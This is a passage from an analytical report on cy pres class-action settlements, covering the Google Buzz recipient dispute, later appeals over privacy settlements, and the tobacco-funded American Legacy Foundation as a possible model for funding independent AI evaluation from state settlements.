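| Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research, Indiana | $300,000 | $300,000 | None reported |
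| YMCA of Greater Long Beach | $500,000 | $300,000 | None reported |
| Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic, Berkeley | $700,000 | $200,000 | None reported |
| Brookings Institution | $165,000 | $165,000 | Yes, less than 0.2% of its budget |
| Youth Radio | $50,000 | $50,000 | None reported |
| **Total** | **$6,065,000** | **$6,065,000** | |

These are the amounts the court awarded, which may differ from what each group received. Ware ordered that any money left over after fees and expenses go to the same recipients in proportion to their awards. On 30 June, Brent Clifton and Warren Sibley appealed against both versions of the order (Clifton and Sibley, 2011, *Notice of Appeal*).

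### Recipients with ties to Google

Rotenberg, Verdi and colleagues (2011) filed EPIC's objection, *Cy Pres Applicants' Objection to Class Counsel's Proposed Cy Pres Distribution*, for all eight applicants. They accused class counsel of favouring Google's allies. Six of the twelve nominees had received money from Google in 2010, and those six would together receive $3,315,000, more than half the total. EPIC claimed that Google was paying these groups to lobby or consult for it.

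Class counsel rejected that claim in *Class Counsel's Response to (1) Cy Pres Applicants' Objection* (Mason, Solen and colleagues, 2011), saying that none of the six groups did paid lobbying or consulting for Google. The figures EPIC cited show that Google funded the groups, but not that it hired them to do anything. Ware did not rule on the accusation.

The response also gave examples of nominees opposing Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Buzz on 16 February 2010, the day EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and the ACLU did so two days later. Both groups had joined Berkeley's Samuelson clinic in opposing a settlement over Google's book-scanning project, partly on privacy grounds. A federal judge rejected that settlement days before class counsel submitted their list.

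These examples are good evidence about the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which received very little from Google and criticised the company anyway, but not about the groups that relied on Google more heavily. The ACLU and the Samuelson clinic had reported no Google money in the first place.

Stanford's Center for Internet & Society was the most difficult case. The class members claimed that Google supplied more than half of the centre's budget and that the centre had agreed to stay out of all litigation involving the company. Mason and colleagues answered that Google paid only a tiny fraction of the university's expenses and could not control what the university said. That doesn't explain why the centre would promise not to take part in lawsuits involving its donor. The centre could still do useful privacy research, but Gmail users who had just sued Google might reasonably have preferred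 a group that was free to sue the company too. Ware awarded the centre $500,000 without mentioning the promise.

Class counsel also argued that past donations from the defendant did not legally bar a group from receiving settlement money. Google had given away more than $150 million in the previous year, much of it to public interest and academic organisations working on technology. A complete ban would have excluded many plausible recipients, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation. EPIC accepted that Ware's order did not ban such groups, but said that money from Google should count against a nominee.

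The class members also objected that Google had helped choose the final twelve recipients, when they thought Ware had meant only to let it suggest candidates. Class counsel replied that courts commonly approve recipients that both sides have agreed on, and cited a settlement that gave up to $10 million to cancer charities. The Buzz agreement also called for the two sides to choose recipients jointly. A court can approve joint selection, but it gives a defendant the chance to keep its least welcome critics off the list.

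The objectors suspected that Google had used that chance. The class members cited a 2009 news report to argue that the company had once pressed the Rose Foundation to direct settlement money away from similar groups. EPIC added that, in its "understanding," the foundation disapproved of the final list but had signed a confidentiality agreement that prevented it from telling the court. EPIC suggested that Ware ask the foundation. Ware did not mention the matter in his final order.

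### EPIC's claim to a share

EPIC argued that excluding it defeated the purpose of cy pres, because no other applicant's work matched the interests of the class as closely. Its staff had tested Buzz, collected users' complaints and written the submission that led to the federal investigation. Class counsel had sued a day later with many of the same claims. In EPIC's view, most of counsel's nominees had shown no interest in Buzz users until there was money to distribute.

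Class counsel replied that EPIC had chosen to go to the Federal Trade Commission, where it apparently could not recover legal fees. As far as they knew, the seven groups objecting alongside EPIC had done no work on Buzz. They also pointed out that EPIC had been selective in crediting a 2008 letter demanding that Google put a privacy link on its homepage. EPIC called it the work of three of the objectors "and others", who included the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, both on class counsel's list.

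EPIC had an interest in the outcome. The eight objectors proposed to divide all the money among themselves and leave nothing for the other 69 applicants. EPIC requested $1,750,000, or 164 percent of its annual budget, and the World Privacy Forum requested five times its own. Several of the proposals covered more than one year, so comparing them with annual budgets somewhat overstates their size. In its reply, EPIC said the court could also combine the two lists.

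EPIC wanted the money for itself, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its rivals' faults, as it seems to have done with its claim about lobbying. Its self-interest does not weaken the evidence that Google funded six nominees, because EPIC took the funding figures from class counsel's submission to the court.

Ware found no "good cause to exclude EPIC" and gave it less than a third of what it had asked for. The other seven objectors received nothing. In explaining the award, he cited EPIC's reputation in internet privacy and its plans for the money, but not its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. In its announcement of the award, EPIC credited the complaint with sweeping new safeguards for Google users.

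### The judge adds a centre at Santa Clara

The Washington Legal Foundation had a different criticism of the $500,000 award to the Markkula Center, which it presented as an example of how easily cy pres can go wrong. It pointed out that the law school at Santa Clara University, where the center is based, listed Ware as a lecturer. Ware had chosen the center as a recipient without mentioning this connection in his order.

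Some facts count in Ware's favour. He had announced in February that he might choose recipients himself, and the Markkula Center is an ethics centre, not part of the law school where he was listed. MediaPost reported that the centre had applied for the money but was not on the lawyers' list, so Ware chose an existing applicant. The centre's director said it would probably develop a model undergraduate curriculum on internet privacy and a website about the choices users face.

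The Markkula Center was still a less obvious choice than EPIC. In his February order, Ware had asked for established programmes directed specifically at internet privacy, but in his final order he described privacy as "one of the subjects" the centre addressed. Dozens of other groups had applied, including some that worked on little besides privacy, so he needed to explain why he preferred this one. A sentence disclosing his connection to the university would have helped readers judge the explanation.

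The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the AOL case shows that a connection like Ware's need not disqualify a judge. But the nomination form in the Buzz case covered only ties to Google, and nobody had to declare ties to the judge or the lawyers. For example, one member of class counsel gave a Harvard Law School email address in the filings, and Harvard's Berkman Center was among the nominees. This does not show the connection affected the choice, but the form gave the court no reason to consider it.

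### How much did the declared ties count?

Ware had required nominees to declare their money from Google but had not set a limit. Class counsel and EPIC disagreed about how to assess the amounts. Class counsel compared Google's donations with each group's whole budget, and for the university centres they preferred to use the whole university's budget. EPIC wanted to compare the donations with what each group spent on internet privacy.

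Google's share of the nominees' funding depends heavily on which budgets are counted. Rotenberg and colleagues added up the declarations and found that Google had given the nominees $5,570,359 in 2010. That was about 2 percent of the twelve groups' combined operating budgets, but 92 percent of their combined budgets for internet privacy programmes. Some of the money may have supported other projects, so the 92 percent figure does not mean that Google paid for nearly all of their privacy work. The 2 percent figure is also misleading, because it combines groups to which Google's donations mattered little with two university centres that depended on them.

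Ware wrote in his order that class counsel's list, apart from a few necessary changes, adequately represented the interests of the class. He did not choose between the measures. The six groups that had received money from Google got $3,015,000, just under half of the total. But his cuts don't seem to have been based on the declarations. The ACLU, the YMCA and the Samuelson clinic, which had reported no money from Google, together got $1 million less than class counsel had proposed, while the Google-funded groups together got $300,000 less.

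The declarations also left out some relationships. Berkeley's Center for Law & Technology reported no contributions for 2010, but the class members found that its website listed Google as a "Corporate Benefactor". Indiana's centre also reported none, although its director advised another organisation that received Google money. Both reports may have been accurate, since Ware had asked only about contributions to the nominee in a single year.

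EPIC noted that the twelve groups would receive slightly more from the settlement than Google had given them in 2010. If Google then reduced its usual donations, the settlement would partly replace money the groups would have received anyway. The 2010 figures could not show whether Google did this, and the final order did not require the company to report its later donations.

According to Consumer Watchdog, privacy groups in a later Google case nonetheless recommended an application process like the one in Buzz to protect against conflicts of interest. The Buzz process had given the objectors figures they could check and Ware a reason to look at the list again. He still had to decide how much a donation from Google should count against a group, and his order does not explain how he decided.

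## What have courts said about cy pres since Google Buzz?

Federal appeals courts have continued to approve class settlements that pay nonprofits and give most class members no money, although more judges now object. In the largest recent example, *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026), two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's storage of people's locations. The Supreme Court has twice left open whether such settlements are lawful.

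Judges usually ask whether the money could reach class members directly, whether the recipient's work matches the harm, and whether the recipient has ties to the defendant, the lawyers or the judge. The table lists the five main appeals since Buzz. All began as private class actions, so no attorney general negotiated the terms.

| Settlement | Complaint | Fund | Class | Equal share before fees | Result on appeal |
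|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Beacon | Showing people's purchases to their friends | $9.5 million | 3.7 million | $2.59 | Upheld, 2012 |
| Google search terms | Sharing searches with outside companies | $8.5 million | 129 million | 7 cents | Sent back, 2019 |
| Google cookies | Tracking people who had blocked cookies | $5.5 million | No exact count | Unknown | Sent back, 2019 |
| Google Street View | Collecting data from home Wi-Fi | $13 million | 60 million | 22 cents | Upheld, 2021 |
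| Google Location History | Storing locations after users switched the setting off | $62 million | 247.7 million | 25 cents | Upheld, 2026 |

### A Facebook executive on the foundation's board

Facebook launched Beacon in November 2007. The program showed a user's friends what the user had bought or rented on other companies' websites. Sean Lane, the lead plaintiff, said it revealed a ring he had bought as a surprise for his wife.

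Facebook agreed to end Beacon and pay $9.5 million, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Lane v. Facebook* (2012). About $3 million covered legal fees, administration and payments to the named plaintiffs. The remaining $6.5 million went to set up the Digital Trust Foundation, which would fund education about online privacy. The Buzz lawyers later cited this foundation as a model to avoid.

One of the foundation's three directors was Tim Sparapani, Facebook's director of public policy. A grant needed two votes, so he could neither approve nor block one alone, but he could veto the plan for replacing directors, which needed all three votes. The foundation could not lobby or bring lawsuits, and lawyers for both sides would monitor its work.

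Four class members objected, and three appealed, arguing that Sparapani's seat created a conflict of interest. The Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement two to one. Judge Procter Hug wrote that a settlement naturally reflects the defendant's interests as well as the plaintiffs'. In his view, Facebook could make sure nobody used the money against it while the foundation still promoted privacy. His reasoning is easier to accept for general education than for research on the defendant, because a study that found a new privacy flaw in Facebook would help the class but hurt the company.

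Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, pointing out that the settlement covered many more people than the original complaint and that all of them gave up their claims for nothing. Facebook could relaunch the same program under another name. He suspected that the foundation might spend its money on videos about Facebook's own privacy settings. The full court let the ruling stand in February 2013, but six judges disagreed, as reported in IAPP's *Court Approves $9.5 Million Settlement* (2013).

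The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, demanded more scrutiny of such ties in the Google cookie case. Google had agreed to pay $5.5 million to cover legal fees and grants to six privacy organisations. The objector complained that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers sat on one recipient's board and that Google regularly donated to four others, according to Porzio, Bromberg & Newman, a law firm.

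The Third Circuit held that a settlement is not automatically unreasonable because it pays only cy pres recipients or because a recipient has ties to the parties (National Law Review's *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement Consumer Privacy Litigation*). It still threw out the approval, calling the trial judge's analysis "cursory" and "insufficient" (Mealey's (2019)). The trial judge had not looked closely enough at how the parties chose the recipients, or at the broad release of users' claims for damages (insideARM's *3rd Cir. Vacates Cy Pres Class Settlement*). Under this approach, Judge Ware would probably have had to explain how much Google's donations counted against the Buzz nominees.

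None of the decisions in these appeals depended on a judge's own connection to a recipient, the problem that had come up in the AOL and Buzz cases.

### When can the money reach class members?

In 2021, the Ninth Circuit approved a settlement that paid nine privacy groups and gave absent class members nothing (Justia's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2021)). Google's Street View cars had collected emails, passwords and other data from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks while photographing roads for its maps. Most people could not know whether a car had recorded their data. A forensic investigation took three years to confirm standing to sue for just eighteen named plaintiffs, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Google Inc. Street View Litigation* (2021).

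Location History was a harder case for cy pres because users might remember whether they had switched the setting off. But Google submitted evidence that it could not reliably identify class members, since people may have several accounts or share one. The class included about three-quarters of the U.S. population. Lawyers received $18.6 million in fees, and 21 organisations shared $42.64 million.

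The objectors expected about 1.5 percent of the class to file claims, which would give each claimant just under $17 before costs. Judge Richard Clifton answered for the majority that the other 98.5 percent would receive nothing. He added that the objectors had not proposed a reliable way to check claims, and that paying administrators would use money that could otherwise fund privacy work.

Judge Danielle Forrest, dissenting, thought that a sworn statement and ordinary checks for fraud might be enough proof. The trial court in *Levi Strauss* took a similar approach, accepting most claims for jeans without receipts. Forrest also asked whether a payment has to be as small as five cents, a dollar or five dollars before a court may give up on distributing it. The Ninth Circuit has never set a limit.

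The trial judge estimated that processing claims would cost $1.9 million if 1 percent of the class filed and $8.2 million if 7 percent did. Each claimant would get about $16 from the money that went to the nonprofits in the first case, and about $2 in the second. Forrest was right that more than $30 million would remain even at the higher rate, but the payments would be worth having only because most people would not file a claim. The majority preferred a small indirect benefit for everyone, although it did not estimate how much the grants would improve privacy.

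Since 2018, Rule 23 has also required judges to consider how effectively a settlement delivers relief to the class. The objectors argued that this wording bars any settlement whose money goes only to third parties. The majority rejected that reading, and Forrest agreed that the court's own precedents ruled it out.

### How closely must the recipient's work match the harm?

Some older class settlements gave money to groups that had little connection with the people the settlements were meant to help. Forrest described one, over the price of NASCAR souvenirs, that funded charities such as the Make-A-Wish Foundation. In another, over pay in the modelling industry, the money went to women's organisations although nearly half the class were men.

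The Ninth Circuit now uses a three-part test from the AOL case. The award must address the aims of the lawsuit, target the class, and be reasonably certain to benefit its members. In the Location History case, the objectors challenged nine of the 21 recipients. The nine included EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had won awards in the Buzz case, and the Rose Foundation, which had administered the Buzz nominations.

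One objection was that Fordham University's project would benefit people in Global South countries instead of the American class. The court replied that Fordham planned to host scholars from those countries to study internet privacy. It also saw no reason why a global project by the Internet Archive or the Electronic Frontier Foundation would not help Americans.

The objectors also said that some recipients did ideological work that many class members opposed. The majority declined to make this part of the test, reasoning that in a class of almost 248 million people, somebody would disagree with almost any recipient. This reasoning is practical, but it does not help a class member whose claim paid for advocacy she would never have supported. She could have opted out, but only if she had noticed the settlement in time.

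The test mainly checks whether an organisation works on the right subject. An applicant with a long record in privacy can pass it without showing that its earlier programmes made anyone's data safer.

### The Supreme Court leaves the question open

The objectors in the Beacon case asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeal. It refused in November 2013, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote a short statement explaining why he agreed. He thought their challenge depended too much on the details of one settlement, according to The UCL Practitioner's *U.S. Supreme Court denies cert. in cy pres case* (2013). He then listed questions the Court had never answered, including when judges should consider cy pres at all, whether a settlement may create a new organisation, how the parties should choose an existing one, and how closely its goals must match the interests of the class. He wrote that the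 Court might need to clarify the limits of cy pres "in a suitable case."

*Frank v. Gaos* looked like that case. Google had agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it shared people's search terms with other companies. The ABA Journal's *SCOTUS requires standing review of case challenging cy pres awards to groups* reported that class counsel would receive about $2 million and absent class members no money. Theodore Frank, a lawyer who has challenged many such settlements, objected as a class member. He also brought the appeal in the cookie case and argued for the objectors in the Location History case.

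The Court agreed to decide whether the settlement was fair, but in 2019 it sent the case back without ruling on cy pres. People who sue in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, and the lower courts had not properly examined whether sharing search terms caused one.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he wanted to decide the question. He argued that payments to nonprofits "are not a form of relief to the absent class members" (Mann, 2019, *Justices sidestep decision on propriety of “cy pres” class-action settlements*). He also thought judges should not count those payments when setting the class lawyers' fees. If other courts adopted that rule, the lawyers would have a strong reason to try paying class members first.

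The 2019 decision cancelled the Ninth Circuit's earlier approval of the search settlement, so that approval no longer binds other judges. Forrest cited this in 2026 when she argued that the majority had little precedent left for treating small payments as impossible, because the objectors in *Lane* had conceded that they were. The majority replied that the payments at issue were as small as those in the court's earlier cases, and that this was enough to support the trial judge's decision.

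Other judges share some of her doubts. In the Street View case, Judge Bridget Bade wrote both the opinion upholding the settlement and a separate concurrence urging courts to reconsider cy pres (Washington Legal Foundation (2022)). The objectors in the Location History case also argued that federal judges have no constitutional power to choose charities, divide money among them and monitor the spending for years. All three judges declined to decide this argument because the objectors had raised it too late, but Forrest called the concern serious.

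### Do class members gain anything?

Besides citing cost and deterrence, defenders of cy pres can point out that it funds experts to work on problems no individual could solve with a refund of a few cents. A better privacy tool, for instance, may help people who never heard of the lawsuit. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that courts already limit cy pres to cases where paying individuals is impracticable or where those who can be paid have been fully compensated.

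However, it is clear what class members give up but hard to prove that they benefit. Kleinfeld asked why Facebook would have paid $9.5 million to bar the Beacon claims if those claims had no value. Forrest similarly argued that nobody would tell the winning plaintiff in an individual lawsuit that a donation to charity compensated him as well as damages would.

The payment may also cost the defendant less than it seems if it replaces the company's usual donations. Cy pres might also lower the settlement total, because a company may offer less when nobody is asking what each person will receive. *State AGs Still Really Don’t Like Cy Pres Class Action Settlements* (2018), by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that attorneys general gave the Supreme Court several examples in which the class recovered far more after a judge rejected a cy pres proposal. The attorneys general chose those examples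 to support their case, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

### Attorneys general on both sides

Eleven attorneys general asked the Third Circuit in 2017 to reject the cookie settlement. They argued that so few people file small claims that each claimant could receive from a few dollars to $20, according to Kelley Drye's *Give the Money to One Percenters, Not to Non-Profits* (2017). They said paying those few people was better than paying no class members. Twenty attorneys general made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in *Frank v. Gaos*, and another group of twenty supported the Location History objectors in 2024. Alaska, Arkansas, Louisiana and Oklahoma joined all three briefs.

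Some of the same offices have also sent settlement money to third parties. Indiana signed the 2018 and 2024 briefs, but its office had spent settlement money on naloxone for police officers under an earlier attorney general. Oklahoma's 2019 settlement with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, funded an addiction research centre at a state university. Colorado signed the 2018 brief and later joined the states that wanted Google to pay for a public education campaign about search engines.

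An attorney general can, without contradiction, insist that class action settlement money go to class members and still use a civil penalty to pay for research. The settlement money resolves the claims of class members, who lose their right to sue, while a civil penalty belongs to the state.

Before the class settlement in the cookie case, Google had paid $39.5 million in fines to settle federal and state cases over the same conduct, according to Justia's *In Re* (2019). Fines go to governments, so browser users received nothing from them either, but those users could still bring their own claims, as they did in the class action.

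The positions are harder to reconcile when a state recovers money for consumers and then gives it to an outside organisation without trying to pay the consumers. The attorneys general told the courts that paying even 1 percent of a class is better than paying no one. By that standard, they should open a claims process before they use restitution for grants. Washington State, which did not sign the 2024 brief, comes closer to this standard because its policy is to pay consumers first.

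Money from a typical SB 53 or RAISE Act case would be a civil penalty, so this objection would rarely apply. The question would instead be whether the attorney general or the legislature should choose the recipient.

### Safeguards that a state settlement lacks

The Beacon case shows how much outside scrutiny a class settlement can receive. Facebook emailed more than 3.6 million class members, posted a notice in their accounts and published another in *USA Today*. Members could leave the settlement, and 108 did. The judge heard from the four objectors at a hearing and explained his approval in writing. Objectors then appealed, which forced the parties to defend Sparapani's seat in public.

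Rule 23 requires none of this when an attorney general settles for the state. People the company harmed may first learn of the deal from a press release, and they usually can't appeal the choice of recipient. The Class Action Fairness Act requires notice to attorneys general of private class action settlements, but it doesn't require notice to consumers when an attorney general settles. Some state laws add protections. California, for example, requires court approval of parens patriae antitrust settlements.

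A judge may also have less to review when a state settles. Google resolved state investigations into Street View by signing an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, a written promise to follow certain rules. The later class settlement extended that promise by several years (Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Approval of Injunctive Relief and Cy Pres Settlement*), so the extension went before a federal judge. When a state does ask a court to enter a consent judgment, the judge does not have to apply Rule 23's fairness test or ask whether a grant is closely enough connected to the people harmed.

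There are reasons to require less of a state. Unlike private class counsel, its lawyers do not usually take a share of the settlement, and voters can remove an attorney general who makes bad deals. A settlement for civil penalties also leaves most people free to sue for their own losses.

The recipient's ties to the company matter just as much. Kleinfeld warned that judges know little about a case beyond what the lawyers tell them, which becomes a problem when both sides want the same outcome. In the Beacon and cookie cases, objectors told the court about these ties. If an attorney general and a frontier developer agreed on an evaluator, both would want the judge to approve it, and nobody in court might have a reason to mention that the developer was already one of the evaluator's clients.

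## What have research and education bodies funded by state settlements achieved?

The clearest results come from the American Legacy Foundation, which the states set up with money from their 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies. A study that its president co-wrote credited its advertising with about a fifth of the fall in teenage smoking between 2000 and 2002. But the foundation, now called Truth Initiative, lost most of its income after five years, and one of the companies funding it claimed in court that its advertisements violated the settlement.

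A committee of attorneys general made grants from a 2004 settlement over the marketing of the drug Neurontin. The Gulf Research Program's money came from federal criminal cases over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, not from a state settlement, but the program shows how a research body can make a fixed sum last for decades. Neither body appears to have an estimate of its overall effect like the one for the tobacco foundation.

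### A foundation inside the tobacco settlement

In November 1998, the four largest American cigarette makers settled dozens of lawsuits with 46 states, according to the American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*. The states had sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Because they sued for themselves rather than for a class of smokers, the settlement money for the foundation was an earmark, not a cy pres award.

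The agreement, published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), gave the foundation two main sources of income. The companies owed it $25 million a year for ten years for its general work. They also paid into a National Public Education Fund for advertising and education, starting with $250 million in 1999. The base amount for each of the next four years was $300 million, which could change with inflation and cigarette sales.

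Cheryl Healton, the foundation's first president, testified for the federal government in its case against the tobacco companies that the education fund had received about $1.3 billion in total (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton*, 2005). She said nobody had offered the foundation anything for her evidence, but she had an obvious interest in showing that its work succeeded and deserved more money.

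The agreement describes the companies' payments as made "at the direction and on behalf of Settling States". This made clear that the tobacco companies were not running an anti-smoking charity, but it also made it harder to argue that the money had never belonged to the states. That could have caused trouble in states where only the legislature may spend state money. The agreement therefore allowed an attorney general who concluded that state law did not permit the arrangement to withdraw the state from that part of the settlement. The companies still owed the full amount unless every state withdrew. A similar term might let New York join a multistate settlement with an AI developer without agreeing to an earmark that its law forbids.

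Eleven directors governed the foundation. The national associations of governors, attorneys general and state legislatures each chose two from their own members, and those six picked five more with expertise in fields such as medicine and public health. The tobacco companies had no seats, whereas Facebook's director of public policy sat on the board of the foundation that the Beacon settlement created.

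Mixing the offices also kept any single attorney general from controlling the spending, but it did not separate the foundation from the people who enforced the settlement. William Sorrell chaired its board while he was Vermont's attorney general, according to On the Media's *The Truth Hurts*.

The agreement barred the foundation from lobbying or taking part in election campaigns. The foundation could spend education fund money only on education about the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, and not on any "personal attack on, or vilification of," a person or company.

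### Why the companies stopped paying

From 2004, the companies owed the education fund another $300 million a year, with no end date. They owed it only if the manufacturers in the settlement had held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market in the previous year. Discount manufacturers that started up after the settlement soon took more than the remaining 0.95 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Campaign at Issue* reported that the four companies' share had fallen to between 92 and 93 percent and that they had stopped paying.

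Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, told the newspaper, "We don't want to say it's a loophole, because we knew it was there." He and his colleagues had not expected the companies to lose so much market share. State officials argued that the companies had informally agreed to keep educating children about smoking. A spokeswoman for R.J. Reynolds responded that the companies had met their financial obligation, which was consistent with the written terms.

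The states had protected their own income much better than the foundation's. Their annual payments have no end date and fall gradually as the companies lose market share. The companies could lose two percentage points from their 1997 share before any reduction applied, and each further point could reduce the payments by 3 percent. A seven-point loss could therefore cost the states 15 percent of their payments, while it cost the foundation the entire $300 million. A state could avoid its reduction by passing and enforcing a law that removed the price advantage of manufacturers outside the settlement.

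About 80 percent of the foundation's funding came from the education fund, Youth Today reported as the payments were ending. Healton and her board had expected the payments to end and saved some of the early money. Spending on the advertising campaign fell from $112.7 million in fiscal 2001 to $58.9 million in 2004, and Healton expected the foundation's total annual budget to settle at $35–40 million by 2009. A later financial downturn reduced the reserves, and the foundation suspended its competitive grants for tobacco control, according to the Partnership to End Addiction.

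The foundation had few ways to protect its income. Healton pointed out that it could not lobby "even for its own survival", so a group of former health secretaries and surgeons general campaigned for it. With her board's approval, she also asked Philip Morris several times to keep paying.

That was awkward for her, because she was also criticising the company at the time. In 2004, she complained that Philip Morris was advertising its website as a source of help with quitting while the site directed visitors to cigarette promotions. Her need for money evidently did not stop her from making that complaint. It is harder to know whether the foundation held back other criticism, because outsiders would not have seen it.

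### Did the advertising reduce smoking?

The country had gone about thirty years without systematic national advertising against tobacco when the foundation launched its "truth" campaign in February 2000 (National Cancer Institute, 2020). The campaign targeted people aged 12 to 17, especially rebellious teenagers who were open to trying cigarettes. It presented facts about disease and about how the companies sold their products, rather than telling teenagers not to smoke. In one advertisement, workers unloaded 1,200 body bags from trucks outside the New York headquarters of Philip Morris to represent the Americans who died each day because of tobacco (Youth Today, 2009).

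Florida had already tried this approach. Two years after its campaign began in 1998, smoking had fallen by 40 percent among the state's middle school students and by 18 percent among its high school students. The foundation's staff considered running their own advertisements in randomly chosen regions first, so they could compare teenagers who had seen them with teenagers who had not. But they decided the Florida results were too good to justify withholding the campaign from anyone and launched it nationally, which made its effect much harder to measure.

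The main study, published in the *American Journal of Public Health* in March 2005, compared students' smoking with the volume of "truth" advertising in each of the country's 210 television markets. The smoking data came from an annual University of Michigan survey in which about 50,000 students reported how much they had smoked in the past 30 days. Advertisers measure volume by multiplying the percentage of the audience that an advertisement reaches by the average number of times those people see it, so reaching half of all teenagers 40 times scores 2,000.

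The researchers sorted the markets into five levels of exposure and tested whether students in the more exposed markets smoked less. Their model adjusted for race, sex, school grade, income and parents' education. It also adjusted for cigarette prices, including state taxes, and for each state's spending on tobacco control, because either could have reduced smoking without the campaign.

Teenagers with more exposure to the "truth" campaign were less likely to smoke, though beyond a fairly high level of exposure, more advertising made no further difference. The researchers projected the earlier decline in smoking forward and estimated that the rate would have fallen by 5.8 percentage points without the campaign. It fell by 7.3 points. They attributed the difference, about 22 percent of the total decline, to the campaign, equivalent to roughly 300,000 fewer teenage smokers in 2002.

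In 2002, 18 percent of students smoked. Without the campaign, the figure would have been about 19.5 percent, so the campaign kept about one in thirteen would-be teenage smokers from smoking. It cost around $294 million in its first three fiscal years, or nearly $1,000 for each of the 300,000 teenagers it kept from smoking, not counting the foundation's salaries and evaluation costs.

The timing supports the result, because the researchers found a significant link between advertising and smoking in 2001 but not in the first few months of the campaign, when it had had little time to work. The adjustment for price also partly addresses the usual objection, raised by the Los Angeles Times (2003), that higher cigarette taxes and bans on smoking in public deserved as much credit for the fall in smoking. The newspaper added that many states had failed to spend their own settlement money on the prevention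 campaigns they had promised.

Public smoking bans are not among the factors Healton listed, so they remain a possible explanation. They would have inflated the estimate of the campaign's effect only if they spread faster in the places that saw more of its advertising. That could have happened, because the less exposed markets tended to be more rural, poorer and less educated. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but a randomised trial would also have dealt with those they could not measure.

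The foundation also had a stake in the answer. Healton was a co-author, and Research Triangle Institute, a foundation contractor, analysed the data. There were some checks. The University of Michigan collected the survey data for its own purposes, university staff took part in the analysis to protect students' confidentiality, and the journal sent the paper to outside reviewers. Overall, the study makes a good case that the campaign had a modest effect.

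Supporters have claimed much larger effects. Before the study appeared, the foundation said its campaign had reduced smoking among high school students by almost 25 percent in two years. The study credited the campaign with 22 percent of the *decline*, a far smaller effect. Laroia and Slaiman, who take Truth Initiative as a model for spending AI settlements, write that the campaign prevented 300,000 young people from becoming smokers "in just one year". Healton testified that this took about eighteen months. Laroia and Slaiman also credit the campaign with helping to bring teenage smoking down from nearly 23 percent in 2000 to under 2 percent today, but the 2005 study covered only the start of that period and attributed most of the decline to other causes.

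### The foundation tests a company's own campaign

The foundation also studied whether Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements against youth smoking worked. The company had been spending around $100 million a year on the campaign for over two years. This study is the closest of the foundation's work to independent safety evaluation, because an outside body was checking a company's claim to be reducing the harm from its product.

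Researchers surveyed people aged 12 to 24 by telephone just before "truth" started and again in late 2000. In the second survey, 22 percent of respondents mentioned "truth" without a prompt, while about 3 percent mentioned Philip Morris's campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke." Respondents who had seen the Philip Morris campaign had 23 percent higher odds of saying they intended to smoke in the next year and were less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business.

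Healton attributed this to rebellious teenagers doing the opposite of what an authority tells them. She acknowledged that teenagers who already smoked might have found the advertisements more memorable. In that case, the campaign would have been reaching the wrong people but not encouraging anyone to smoke. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with a survey of this kind.

Healton described the dispute that followed as mostly about data. Philip Morris asked for the complete survey results before the study came out. The foundation answered many of the company's questions but withheld the full data until publication, partly because its advisers feared that the company would use them to discredit the findings in advance. The foundation then put the data on its website for anyone to analyse.

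Philip Morris argued that the survey had missed some of its advertisements and that the researchers had weighted some groups incorrectly. One of its consultants found an error in the published statistics, which the foundation corrected. The company never shared its own evidence on whether "Think. Don't Smoke" worked. The campaign went off the air shortly after the study's findings reached the press, but Healton's account does not establish that the study was the reason.

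The foundation could do this research without the company's permission because it saw the advertisements on television and telephoned the audience itself. An independent evaluator of AI models may need the developer to give it access to a model before release, so money alone would not give it the same freedom.

### Can a funded body criticise the company that pays?

In early 2002, the tobacco company Lorillard announced that it would sue the American Legacy Foundation over its "truth" advertisements. The foundation went to court first, arguing that Lorillard could not sue it for breaking a settlement the foundation had never signed (California Healthline, *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads*). Lorillard then filed its own suit, accusing the foundation of "a campaign of offensive statements" (California Healthline, *Lorillard Tobacco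 Co. Sues Foundation Over ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign*).

The case turned on the ban on personal attacks and vilification, two terms the settlement did not define. Lorillard gave four advertisements as examples:

- In "Shredder", two young people outside a tobacco company's offices offered its staff a huge machine for destroying embarrassing documents. One of the documents called today's teenager "tomorrow's potential regular customer".
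- In "Hypnosis", a van drove through a wealthy suburb at night, playing a recording that urged tobacco executives to find other jobs.
- In "Lie Detector", young people tried to deliver a lie detector to a marketing executive because her company had made contradictory statements about whether nicotine was addictive.
- In "Dog Walker", a radio advertisement, a man telephoned Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

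The foundation won in a lower court in 2005, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2006. The lower court had thought that phrases such as "Big Tobacco" were too general to count as references to a company. The Supreme Court disagreed on this point because the ban covered companies "individually or collectively", so criticism of the industry could fall under the ban even if it named no company.

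The court then had to decide what "personal attack" and "vilification" meant. Lorillard wanted "personal attack" to include negative criticism of a company's conduct, which would have covered almost any advertisement about how cigarette makers behaved. The foundation wanted it to mean a hostile attack on someone's private life. The judges consulted dictionaries and chose a meaning between the two, defining a personal attack as a verbal assault made in an "invidious, disparaging, belligerent, offensive, and fiercely or severely critical manner". Vilification had to be "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous".

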